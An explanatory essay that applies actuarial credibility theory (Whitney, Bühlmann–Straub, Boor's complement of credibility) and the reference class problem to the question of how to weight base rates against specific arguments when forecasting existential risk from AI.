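# Credibility Theory and the Weighting of Base Rates Against Specific Evidence in AI Forecasts

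## Outside views, inside views and the disagreement about AI

Credibility theory is the part of actuarial science that deals with limited data. An insurer pricing a policy for a new customer has a little data on that customer and a lot on similar customers, and credibility theory provides a formula for combining the two. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. They can look at how often comparable things happened in the past, or they can reason from what they know about AI itself, and the two methods often produce very different estimates. Psychologists who study forecasting have worked on the conflict between these methods since the 1970s.

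### The textbook that took eight years

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years and clustered around two.

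Then Kahneman asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, about other teams that had started from scratch. Fox could think of quite a few, and about 40 percent of them had never finished. The rest had taken seven to ten years from that stage. When Kahneman asked how this team compared with those, Fox rated it slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

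The other teams are a *reference class*, a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to inform the forecast. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. Here, the base rate of giving up is 40 percent. An *outside view* is a forecast based on the outcomes of a reference class. An *inside view* is a forecast based on the details of the case itself and the causes at work in it. The textbook team's inside view was based on the number of chapters to write and the pace so far.

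Fox's written guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's. He knew the history of the other teams but did not connect it with the forecast until someone asked. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, treat this as part of a general tendency among decision makers to see their problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. In the textbook case, this neglect led to a serious error because the plan left so much out. The first chapters were easier than the later ones, and commitment was probably highest early on. Nobody had allowed for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises that followed. Each was unlikely, but something of the kind is likely to go wrong on a long project. A base rate accounts for such mishaps without anyone having to imagine them, because the earlier teams had mishaps of their own.

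One story is weak evidence. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast a fluke and makes the more modest claim that a properly chosen reference class puts the forecaster roughly in the right range.

### Starting from the average and moving

Kahneman's procedure is to begin with the base rate and then adjust it for the details of the case. Suppose a forecaster has to guess a woman's height knowing only that she lives in New York City. The best guess is the average height of women in the city. If the forecaster then learns that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, the guess goes up. Statisticians call the belief held before the new evidence the *prior* and the belief held after it the *posterior*. Each is a probability distribution over possible heights, which the best guess summarizes as a single number.

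The hard part is deciding how far to move from the average, which depends partly on how widely the cases in the reference class vary. Suppose four teams in one class took 7, 8, 9 and 10 years to finish, while four in another took 2, 5, 12 and 15. These invented times have the same *mean* (the total divided by the number of cases), 8.5 years. But their *variance* (the average squared distance from the mean), which measures how widely the results scatter, is 1.25 for the first class and 27.25 for the second. A forecaster using the first class has good reason to stay near 8.5 years whatever the new team's plan looks like. In the second class, the mean is a poor guide to any single team, so examining the plan closely could improve the forecast a great deal.

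The quality of the specific evidence matters as well. A tall son is a hint about a woman's height, but measuring her would give much better evidence. Kahneman describes starting from the baseline and then adjusting, but he gives no rule for the size of the adjustment. Fox's judgment that the team was "below average, but not by much" made the textbook forecast slightly more pessimistic than the base rate, but the people in the room had to decide by how much.

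### A gap that discussion did not close

Weighting base rates and specific evidence badly when planning a textbook wastes some years of work, but in AI forecasting the choice of weights can determine whether a person thinks human extinction this century is a remote possibility or a leading concern.

The best-known but now dated measurement of the disagreement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June through October 2022. Its participants were 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts in fields such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. They forecast a long list of dangers to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%.

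The groups were also divided internally. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that a quarter of the AI experts gave estimates of 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more. The experts were also not a representative sample of their professions. According to figures that readers took from the tournament report and discussed under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts across all subjects had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out during the tournament. The 3% figure therefore describes the people who took part and may not represent the opinion of AI experts in general.

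In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They note that this would be puzzling if the participants had been methodically revising their priors in light of the evidence. They think it less puzzling if participants were looking for confirmation, on questions where nobody could be embarrassed by the answer for decades.

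*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a follow-up study from April and May 2023 that looked for the source of the disagreement. Eleven people who were sceptical of AI risk and eleven who were worried about it spent eight weeks working through their differences. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause either human extinction or a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The organizers had picked the groups because they disagreed, which partly explains the width of the gap. It is harder to explain why the gap persisted, since the participants put in dozens of hours and could summarize each other's arguments well. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans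 in nearly all economically relevant mental work.

The two groups trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps are much use for forecasting. The worried group was more willing to give such arguments weight. It could also point to the past, when the arrival of a more intelligent species, humans, often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. So the disagreement is partly about which past cases to count, but much of it is about how to weight the evidence. Two people with the same base rates and the same arguments can reach very different forecasts if one mostly believes the base rates and the other mostly believes the arguments.

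The combined forecast depends heavily on how much weight each view gets. Here, 0.12% roughly represents the outside view and 20% the inside view, though both groups used both kinds of evidence. The weighted average is about 2% if the inside view gets a tenth of the weight, about 10% if the weights are equal, and about 18% if the inside view gets nine tenths. These weights are invented, and nothing in the two forecasts favors one set over another.

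### Newer numbers

Participants in the 2022 tournament made their last updates a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but that accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to views about long-run risk.

The numbers in public debate are now often higher. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists that figure alongside estimates from other prominent people, including "above zero" from Sam Altman of OpenAI, 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and more than 95% from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human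 extinction at at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Others avoid giving a number, such as the researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as quoted in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

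These statements come from individuals who chose to speak up, and they concern different outcomes over different periods, so they cannot show that overall opinion has moved since 2022. Shendruk's more basic objection is that AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no record from which to calculate a probability, and an estimate is "a hunch with a percent sign". Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument by comparison with insurance. An insurer can set a driver's premium using the accidents of other drivers in the same city, and can narrow the group by age or type of car. They argue that no class of past cases is close enough to extinction by AI to justify a number.

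Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability, with no date attached, that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Grace and colleagues had put the same question to AI researchers in 2023. The 1,321 who answered had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0 to 70%.

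The models' agreement is probably not strong evidence, even though the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the researchers' answers was five times that of the models'. Kauk's explanation is that the models' answers are not independent judgments. They probably reflect human writing in the training data, including published polls of experts, and the developers' choices about how a model should behave. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. If that is right, the 241 answers carry far less information than 241 separate observations would. Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheap end to about 13% at the expensive end. Simple echoing does not predict this pattern, and its cause is still unknown.

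### A term that has spread

Many people would call a poll of experts an outside view. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, wrote *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) to stop this sort of usage. He listed the things that people in conversations about AI had described as taking the outside view, which included forecasting from a reference class, extending a trend line, deferring to expert surveys or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. His list of things described as inside views was just as mixed, and one well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both lists.

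Kokotajlo thought each of the methods was useful in some situations but objected to the unearned credibility that the term "outside view" could give them. Research on forecasting supports the use of reference classes, so a person who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely" gains some credibility from that research even when they only feel that the claim is weird. Kokotajlo estimated that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class, and proposed replacing both "outside view" and "inside view" with the name of the actual method.

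In the online discussion that followed, a critic replied that most items on the list are still statistical reasoning from similar cases, so removing a few would be enough. The critic's example was a once-popular argument that AI had reached the intelligence of an insect just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, which suggested that human-level AI would arrive when computers reached the power of a human brain. Clever people had been announcing insect-level AI for decades, and the critic thought that this record, a loose reference class, should have made the newer claim less convincing. A reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay defended the two terms on other grounds, saying that they separate methods based on patterns from methods based on mechanisms and that it helps to know which kind of argument is being made.

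The critics have a point about how loosely people use "outside view" in ordinary conversation. But a credibility formula needs cases to count and outcomes to measure, and distrust of strange claims provides neither. An expert survey doesn't provide a base rate either, because it samples opinions about the future rather than past outcomes. From here on, "outside view" means only a forecast made from the outcomes of a reference class, and deference, trend lines and suspicion of strange claims go by their own names.

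Kokotajlo also describes a method that had become common among people thinking about AI. They make some outside-view forecasts, add some inside-view forecasts if they feel expert enough, and average them with weights chosen by intuition. He thinks this is a mistake and denies that the research on forecasting recommends it. Actuaries also take weighted averages, but they calculate the weights from the amount of data on the case at hand and from how much results vary within and between cases. No published work appears to apply their method directly to AI timelines or to existential risk from AI, so it remains an open question whether a formula built for insurance premiums can determine how much weight each view should get there.

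## How credibility theory sets the weight

Workers' compensation insurance pays employees for injuries at work. A large machine shop has accidents every year, so an insurer can base the shop's premium on its own record, on the average for all machine shops, or on a mixture of the two. The record and the average usually differ, and in *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), Whitney set out to find the proper weight for each.

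Four years earlier, in *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary* (1914), Mowbray had asked the narrower question of how much data an insurer needs before it can rely on that data alone. Mowbray called a rate dependable if it was very likely to be close to the true rate, for example if it had a 90% chance of being within 10% of it. By that standard, an insurer would have to observe 4,605 workers for a year to get a dependable rate of temporary disability, which Mowbray took to affect about 5.5% of workers annually. For fatal accidents, at 0.06% a year, the insurer would need 448,264 workers, and hardly any employer is that large. Mowbray's test could show that an employer's record of deaths was too small to rely on, but not what the insurer should use instead.

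Whitney's answer was a weighted average:

estimate = Z × (own average) + (1 − Z) × (group average)

The weight Z, normally between 0 and 1, is the *credibility factor*. The estimate that receives the remaining weight, here the group average, is the *complement of credibility*. Whitney assumed that the true accident rates within a class follow a bell curve. After several approximations, he derived a simple formula in which Z grows with the amount of data.

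American insurers used formulas of this general kind for decades. Bühlmann wrote in *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967) that the formulas had done an excellent job, and that this success had led many actuaries to look for a proof from more general principles. Bühlmann's own derivation works for distributions of any shape. In 1970 Bühlmann and Erwin Straub published a version for customers of varying size.

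### Deriving the formula

Suppose an insurer covers many firms of the same kind and size. Each firm has a true rate, the number of incidents a year it would average over the very long run if nothing about the firm changed. Nobody can observe this rate. The insurer sees only *n* years of results, which scatter around it.

The formula depends on two variances. The *process variance* is the random scatter of one firm's yearly results around its true rate. This variance differs between firms, so the formula uses its average across firms, *v*. The *between-case variance*, *w*, measures how much the true rates differ from firm to firm. Actuaries call it the variance of the hypothetical means.

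Let T be the firm's true rate, X its own average over *n* years, and G the group average. The error of the weighted estimate is then

ZX + (1 − Z)G − T = Z(X − T) + (1 − Z)(G − T)

The first part of the error comes from luck, because a few years of results rarely match the true rate exactly. The second part comes from the firm differing from the average firm. A larger Z increases the first part and reduces the second.

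Bühlmann's aim was to make the squared error as small as possible on average, over all the firms in the group and all the records they might have. Squaring the expression gives the square of each part plus a term that multiplies the two parts together. This last term averages to zero, because good and bad luck cancel out whatever a firm's true rate is. The average of (X − T)² is *v*/*n*, since averaging *n* independent years divides the variance by *n*. The average of (G − T)² is *w*, by definition. So

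expected squared error = Z²*v*/*n* + (1 − Z)²*w*

The minimum is where the derivative with respect to Z equals zero:

2Z*v*/*n* − 2(1 − Z)*w* = 0

Solving for Z gives *w*/(*w* + *v*/*n*). Multiplying the top and bottom by *n*/*w* puts it in the usual form:

Z = *n*/(*n* + K), where K = *v*/*w*

K is the *credibility constant*. It equals the number of observations at which the firm's own record and the group average get equal weight.

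The derivation above assumes that the two weights add up to one and that the group average is the right thing to mix in. Dean (2005), in *Topics in Credibility Theory*, derives the same formula without either assumption, by finding the best estimate among all those that add a constant to a multiple of the firm's average.

More years of data and larger differences between firms raise Z, while noisier yearly results lower it. The firm's own average doesn't appear in the formula for Z, so a very bad record gets the same weight as an ordinary one. Dean also shows the result more quickly by weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance, where the variance is *v*/*n* for the firm's record and *w* for the group average. The same method can combine other pairs of estimates if both are unbiased and their errors are independent.

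### A firm with a bad record

Take an invented group of firms that average 4 incidents a year, with a process variance of 4 and a between-case variance of 1. K is 4. One firm has averaged 8 incidents a year over three years, so Z = 3/(3 + 4) = 3/7, or about 0.43. The estimate of its true rate is

(3/7 × 8) + (4/7 × 4) = 40/7, or about 5.7 incidents a year

Statisticians call this movement towards the group average *shrinkage*. It makes the estimates more accurate across the group, though it can make the estimate for a particular firm worse. With three years of data on every firm, using only each firm's own record would give an expected squared error of about 1.33, using the group average for every firm would give 1, and using the weighted estimate would give about 0.57.

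Now suppose the between-case variance is 4 instead of 1 and everything else stays the same. K falls to 1, Z rises to 3/4, and the estimate becomes 7. The same record gets more weight because a group with widely differing true rates contains more firms that really do average 7 or 8 incidents a year, so bad luck is a less likely explanation for the record. Whitney made this argument in words before doing any algebra. The spread of finishing times mattered for the same reason in the invented classes of textbook teams.

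The table shows Z for the invented group with three different between-case variances.

| Years of record | Variance 0.25 (K = 16) | Variance 1 (K = 4) | Variance 4 (K = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

One year of data from a very mixed group earns more weight than ten years from a group of near-identical firms.

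### Finding the variances

Whitney called the spread of true rates within a class "the most difficult question of all". Measuring it separately for every class was impractical in 1918, so Whitney's committee tried various assumptions, checked the results against underwriters' judgment, and had to rely on judgment for K as well.

Dean describes three ways to choose K today. An actuary can pick it by judgment, look for the value that would have given the best predictions in the past, or estimate the two variances from data. To estimate the process variance, the actuary measures how much each customer's yearly results vary around that customer's average, then averages over customers. To estimate the between-case variance, the actuary measures the variance of the customers' averages and subtracts *v*/*n*, the part expected from luck, because the averages would differ somewhat even if all the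 true rates were identical.

The subtraction can give a negative number. In one of Dean's examples, a customer has 0, 3 and 0 claims in three years and another has 2, 1 and 2. Their averages are 1 and about 1.67, but the yearly results vary so much that the estimated between-case variance is −1/3. A variance can't be negative, so the actuary sets it to zero. Z is then zero as well, and both customers get the group average. With only two customers, this is weak evidence that their true rates are the same, since it means only that the data can't show a difference.

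A larger example uses 1,000 car insurance policies over three years. Dean assumes that each policy's claims follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, in which the variance equals the mean. The average is 0.228 claims a year, and the estimated K is about 11.5, so three years of data get a weight of about 0.21. The estimate is 0.18 claims a year for a driver with no claims and 0.53 for a driver with five, whose own average is 1.67. Under this model, even five claims in three years are mostly bad luck, because true rates vary little compared with the scatter in any one driver's record.

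K doesn't have to be exact. Dean says that a reasonable value should give much the same final results as the most precise one. In the invented group of firms, an actuary who used K = 8 when the right value was 4 would raise the expected squared error by only about 10%, though the estimate for the firm with the bad record would still fall noticeably, from 5.7 to 5.1. An actuary who was wrong about K by a factor of a hundred couldn't count on such similar results.

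### Customers of different sizes

A firm with 1,000 employees reveals more about its true accident rate in a year than a firm with 10. The Bühlmann–Straub model handles this by counting units of exposure, such as employees, insured vehicles or payroll, instead of years. The results become averages per unit, and the model assumes that doubling the exposure halves the process variance. Years with more exposure count for more in the firm's own average. The formula keeps its shape:

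Z = *m*/(*m* + K)

Here *m* is the total exposure over all the years, and the process variance in K is the variance for a single unit.

Dean applies it to group health insurance. The average cost across all policies is 2,400 per insured person. The process variance is 250,000,000 and the between-case variance is 500,000, so K is 500. One client with 240 insured people had costs of 3,000 per person in a year. Its record gets a weight of 240/740, about 0.32, and the estimate is about 2,595 per person. If the client had 2,400 insured people and the same average cost, the weight would be 0.83 and the estimate about 2,897.

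The model can give large customers too much weight. Dean warns that a large customer often doesn't behave like many small independent ones combined. For example, people who work in the same building can catch the same flu, so 2,400 employees may supply much less information than 2,400 unconnected people would. Similarly, Kauk's 241 language models may supply less information than 241 independent models would.

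### The older rule

Mowbray's question led to a separate tradition called *limited-fluctuation credibility*. An actuary decides how much random fluctuation is tolerable, then calculates how many claims are needed to stay within that limit. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, describe a common standard that requires a 90% chance that the observed claim frequency is within 5% of the true frequency. In a normal distribution, 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so for Poisson counts the standard requires (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082 claims. With at least that many claims, the data get a weight of 1 and the group average gets none. With fewer, the usual weight for the data is the square root of the ratio of the number of claims to 1,082.

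The firm with the bad record had 24 incidents in three years. Under this rule, Z is the square root of 24/1,082, or about 0.15, and the estimate is 4.6. The rule gives the same weight whether the between-case variance is 1 or 4, although the least-squares formula gives 0.43 when the variance is 1 and 0.75 when it is 4.

An actuary using the older rule checks only whether the data are stable, not how well the group average predicts an individual firm. Venter points out in *Credibility* that actuaries can allow for the group average's accuracy informally when they choose how much fluctuation to accept. Mahler and Dean admit that this choice involves "somewhat arbitrary judgments" but say the rule has been very useful for decades.

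Venter also objects to the phrase "the credibility of the data", because it suggests that the weight is a property of the data. Under the least-squares formula, the same three years of incidents get more weight when the alternative estimate is poor than when it is good. The strength of the base rate therefore matters as much as the strength of the specific evidence. A forecaster who asks only whether the specific evidence is strong enough to trust is using Mowbray's test for a purpose it was not designed for.

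### The link to Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating a prior to a posterior with new evidence. In the insurance problem, the prior is the distribution of true rates across the group. Updating it with the firm's record gives a posterior distribution for that firm's true rate. The mean of this posterior has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate.

An actuary generally needs the full prior and the full distribution of yearly results to calculate the posterior mean, but only the group average and the two variances to use the credibility formula. Bühlmann showed that this formula gives the best linear approximation to the posterior mean, meaning no other estimate of the form "a constant plus a multiple of the firm's average" comes closer on average.

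For some models the approximation is exact. One of them concerns an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a project being finished on time. Suppose the probability of success differs from one kind of project to another, and the prior for it is a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, described by two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and for a given mean, a larger *a* + *b* makes it narrower. The textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the posterior mean after *x* successes in *n* attempts as

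(*a* + *x*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

A little algebra splits this into two parts:

[*n*/(*n* + *a* + *b*)] × (*x*/*n*) + [(*a* + *b*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*)] × [*a*/(*a* + *b*)]

The first part contains the observed success rate, *x*/*n*, and the second contains the prior mean. The weight on the observed rate is *n*/(*n* + K), with K = *a* + *b*. Dividing the average process variance by the between-case variance gives the same K, because the average process variance is *ab*/[(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)] and the between-case variance is that amount divided by *a* + *b*.

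A beta prior has the same effect on the estimate as *a* + *b* earlier attempts, of which *a* succeeded, and K is that number of attempts. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, the prior mean is 10% and K is 10. If three of the next ten attempts succeed, Z is 1/2 and the estimate is 20%, halfway between 10% and the observed 30%. Two forecasters who agree on a base rate can still disagree a good deal about how much these ten attempts should change it. A forecaster with *a* = 10 and *b* = 90 also starts at 10%, but has a K of 100 and would move only to about 12%.

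Jewell's *Credible Means Are Exact Bayesian for Exponential Families* (1974) extended the exact result to a large class of models that includes counts, yes-or-no events and normally distributed measurements, each with a prior of a matching mathematical form. The original claim was slightly too broad, so Jewell's *Regularity Conditions for Exact Credibility* later added a condition on how the prior behaves at the edges of its range. Kaas, Dannenburg and Goovaerts's *Exact Credibility for Weighted Observations* extended the theorem to the Bühlmann–Straub model.

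Outside these models, the formula can give an estimate that a person can easily see is wrong. Suppose half the coins in a drawer are fair and half have heads on both sides. Someone takes out a coin and tosses it twice, getting one head and one tail. The average chance of heads across the drawer is 0.75, the average process variance is 0.125 and the between-case variance is 0.0625, so K is 2 and Z is 1/2. The credibility estimate of the chance of heads is therefore 0.625. But a coin that has landed tails must be fair, so the right answer is 0.5. The estimate is wrong because the formula counts the tail as just one more observation.

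### What the derivation assumed

Each step of the derivation relied on a condition that a real problem may not meet.

1. All the cases come from one population, and the group average and between-case variance describe that population. Before looking at the records, the forecaster knows nothing that distinguishes the cases in a way that bears on their rates, a condition that statisticians call *exchangeability*. An insurer that already knows a firm makes fireworks shouldn't shrink its estimate towards the average for bakeries.

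2. Each case provides repeated observations around a true rate that stays the same, and luck in one year is independent of luck in the next. Dean calls the constant rate a major assumption that is easily violated, since young drivers improve with experience and businesses adopt safety procedures. Catastrophes are a problem for independence, because one explosion can kill many workers at once. Whitney's theory excluded them, and Mowbray warned against using the earlier test, without major changes, in industries such as coal mining and blasting.

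3. The forecaster knows the average process variance and the between-case variance. In practice people estimate them, and Dean notes that the formula is then no longer strictly optimal. When there are few cases, or only one observation of each, the data may say almost nothing about one or both variances, and K depends on outside assumptions.

4. The cost of an error is proportional to its square. An error of 2 therefore counts the same whether the true rate is 100 or 0.1, although in the second case the estimate is wrong by a factor of about twenty. Dean, who credits Venter with this example, suggests working with logarithms when percentage errors matter more. That changes the quantity being averaged, so both the variances and the weight can change with it.

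## Choosing the reference class

In the car insurance example, three years of a driver's own record had a weight (Z) of about 0.21, so almost four fifths of each estimate came from the average of all 1,000 policies. When Z is this low, the choice of group matters more than the exact value of Z. *The Complement of Credibility* (Boor, 1996) is a guide for actuarial students to making that choice.

One of Boor's examples concerns a small class of customers that cost an insurer $50 per unit of exposure last year. The class belongs to a rate group that averaged $55, and all the insurer's customers together averaged $68. If the class's own record gets a weight of 0.2, a number chosen here for illustration, combining it with the group average gives an estimate of $54, while combining it with the overall average gives $64.40. Doubling the weight to 0.4 and keeping the group average would only lower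 the $54 estimate to $53.

### What makes a good complement

Boor lists six desirable qualities of a complement, three statistical and three practical. The complement should be accurate, meaning that it predicts next year's costs with small errors. It should be unbiased, so that over many estimates it is not too high or too low on average. It should also be independent, meaning that its errors are unrelated to the errors in the customer's own data. On the practical side, the data should be available and the calculation should be easy. The insurer should also be able to explain what the complement has to do with the customer's costs, since customers with good records tend to complain when an insurer treats them like everyone else.

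In the example, the grand total covers 2,700 units of exposure and the rate group only 800, so luck affects the total less. But the total includes other groups that averaged $48, $72 and $94, and Boor estimates that this gives it roughly $15 of bias. An estimate's expected squared error is its variance plus the square of its bias, so a $15 bias adds 225. The rate group is the better complement if its variance and squared bias add up to less than that. Its three-year average of $57 is close to its one-year average of $55, which suggests that luck is not distorting it much, and Boor chooses the one-year figure.

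Independence was the new item on the list. Let *r* and *s* be the typical sizes of the errors in the customer's record and in the complement (the square roots of their average squared errors), and let ρ be the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If both estimates are unbiased and the actuary uses the best possible weight, the combined estimate has an expected squared error of

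*r*²*s*²(1 − ρ²)/(*r*² + *s*² − 2ρ*rs*)

Swapping the two errors doesn't change this expression. When they are equally large, the expression simplifies to *r*²(1 + ρ)/2. Combining independent estimates then halves the squared error. At a correlation of 0.8 the reduction is only a tenth, and at 1 there is none. This is one reason Boor would not combine the class's one-year figure with its three-year figure of $64, which includes the same year.

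### When the outside data don't fit

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Credibility Procedures* (2013), also known as Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25, covers how American actuaries blend a customer's data with other data. Under the standard, the other data should resemble the customer's in the characteristics that matter, such as the kind of coverage or how often claims occur. If they don't, and the actuary can't adjust for the differences, the actuary should not use them.

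Adjustments can be rough. Boor imagines an insurer that covers many art stores but very few picture-framing shops. Framing shops are much like art stores except for the wood and sawdust. The actuary might start from the fire rate for art stores and add a tenth of the difference between that rate and the rate for lumberyards. The tenth is a judgment, but the actuary can explain that it corrects for the wood and sawdust.

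When no relevant outside data exist, the standard has the actuary rely on professional judgment, taking account of whatever data the customer has. The least-squares credibility formula gives a more definite answer. Feldblum's *The Complement of Credibility*, a published discussion of Boor's paper, illustrates it with a new kind of policy. Nobody has any idea what claims will cost, so the regulator picks a random number, $670. After five years, sparse data point to $245. Because the random number carries no information, the formula gives the data a weight of 1 and the estimate is $245, however shaky the data are. An actuary using the older limited-fluctuation rule with a weight of 40% on the data would charge $500, because that rule is meant to prevent sudden changes in price.

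When there is no usable reference class, the case's own evidence gets all the weight, whether that evidence is good or bad. So showing that no reference class applies to AI isn't a reason to think the probability of a catastrophe is either low or high.

### A problem older than actuarial science

Philosophers have discussed the choice of class since John Venn raised it in 1866. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) adapt a definition from the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), under which the *reference class problem* arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome occurs at different frequencies in each.

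In 1949, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. A life insurer estimating whether a customer named Alice will die within a year would look at people of her age, sex and medical history. If the insurer looks for people like Alice in every respect, it will find nobody. It has to ignore some differences, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which ones when several classes are equally narrow.

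Roth and Tolbert illustrate this with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, 10 paid. Ten attendees were former boy scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three were Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only attendee in both groups. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% judging by the whole crowd, 10% judging by the scouts and 33% judging by the Canadians. Nobody has statistics on any other Canadian former scouts.

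These numbers happen to be enough to show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would return. This example fits Thorn's argument against Reichenbach, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, that people can often draw a reasonable conclusion from two conflicting classes even without data on their overlap.

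Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions and checks them. Suppose two statistical models give very different chances of readmission for many of a hospital's patients. The hospital can group the patients on whom the models disagree and see how many come back. At least one model will be wrong about that group, and the hospital can correct it. But this check requires many patients, so the problem remains for a single prediction about a single case. An insurer that prices framing shops like art stores will eventually find out whether that was a mistake. A forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction concerns one event, so a forecaster who chose the wrong class might never learn of it.

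### Using several classes at once

A forecaster can combine several reference classes instead of picking one. In the insurance example, the actuary could first combine the rate group's $55 with the grand total of $68, then combine the result with the class's own $50. With an invented weight of 0.75 on the group, the first step gives $58.25. With a weight of 0.2 on the class's own record, the second step gives a final estimate of $56.60. The overall weights are 0.2 on the class, 0.6 on the group and 0.2 on the grand total.

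Picking one reference class gives it all of the complement's weight. If the actuary uses several levels, the data can influence how that weight is divided among them, just as they influence Z. Insurers do this. Harwayne's method for workers' compensation, as Feldblum describes it, weights a class's record in one state, the national record for the same class and the current rate. The actuary first adjusts the national figures for differences in overall costs between states.

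The forecaster still has to decide which groups belong inside which, and Alfred's case shows that classes can overlap without either containing the other. The forecaster also has to decide where the widest group ends. Its average has no wider average to move towards, so any bias in it passes into every estimate below it. Boor notes that actuaries setting rates for a whole country often have no larger group to use, so they use the present rate, adjusted for inflation. This is reasonable for insurance costs, which rarely change drastically from one year to the next, but people forecasting AI disagree about whether the world will go on changing at its usual pace.

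### Reference class tennis

The best-known argument over reference classes for AI took place on two blogs between 2008 and 2010. It concerned the "singularity", a sudden transformation of the world that some people expected self-improving AI to cause. In *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, the blogger taw grouped this expectation with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. Taw described this class as huge, with a success rate of 0%, and invited readers to find a convincing class in which a singularity was likely.

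The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed a very different class. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he described history as long periods of steady growth separated by rare jumps to a faster rate. He counted perhaps four jumps, which came with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He concluded that another was perhaps overdue, that it would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to every month.

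The rough calculation can be reproduced from doubling times that Yudkowsky quotes from Hanson. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, the population of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy most recently about every 15 years. Each kind of growth was faster than the one before it, by factors of about 150, 270 and 57. Dividing the 15-year doubling time by factors in this range gives a new doubling time of 3 to 14 weeks, somewhat longer than Hanson's forecast.

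Hanson takes the size of the jump from the reference class, but not the level of growth. Actuaries have a similar technique. Boor simulates a class of customers whose true costs are always half the average of their group. Estimates that use the group's average as the complement are consistently too high. Estimates that apply the group's percentage change to the class's existing rate also start too high, but soon become nearly unbiased. The technique lets a forecaster learn from cases that differ greatly in scale, provided they change by similar proportions. Boor's simulated groups do so by design, but the largest of Hanson's three ratios is almost five times the smallest.

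Yudkowsky answered taw with his own class, "beliefs the future will be just like the past", and gave it a success rate of zero too. He called this exchange of classes "reference class tennis". *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* argues that he could just as well compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which would suggest that cautious forecasts will look foolish. Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that the right class had been obvious. If AI transformed the economy gradually, people would say that it resembled farming, and if nothing happened, they would say that it resembled old prophecies of the apocalypse.

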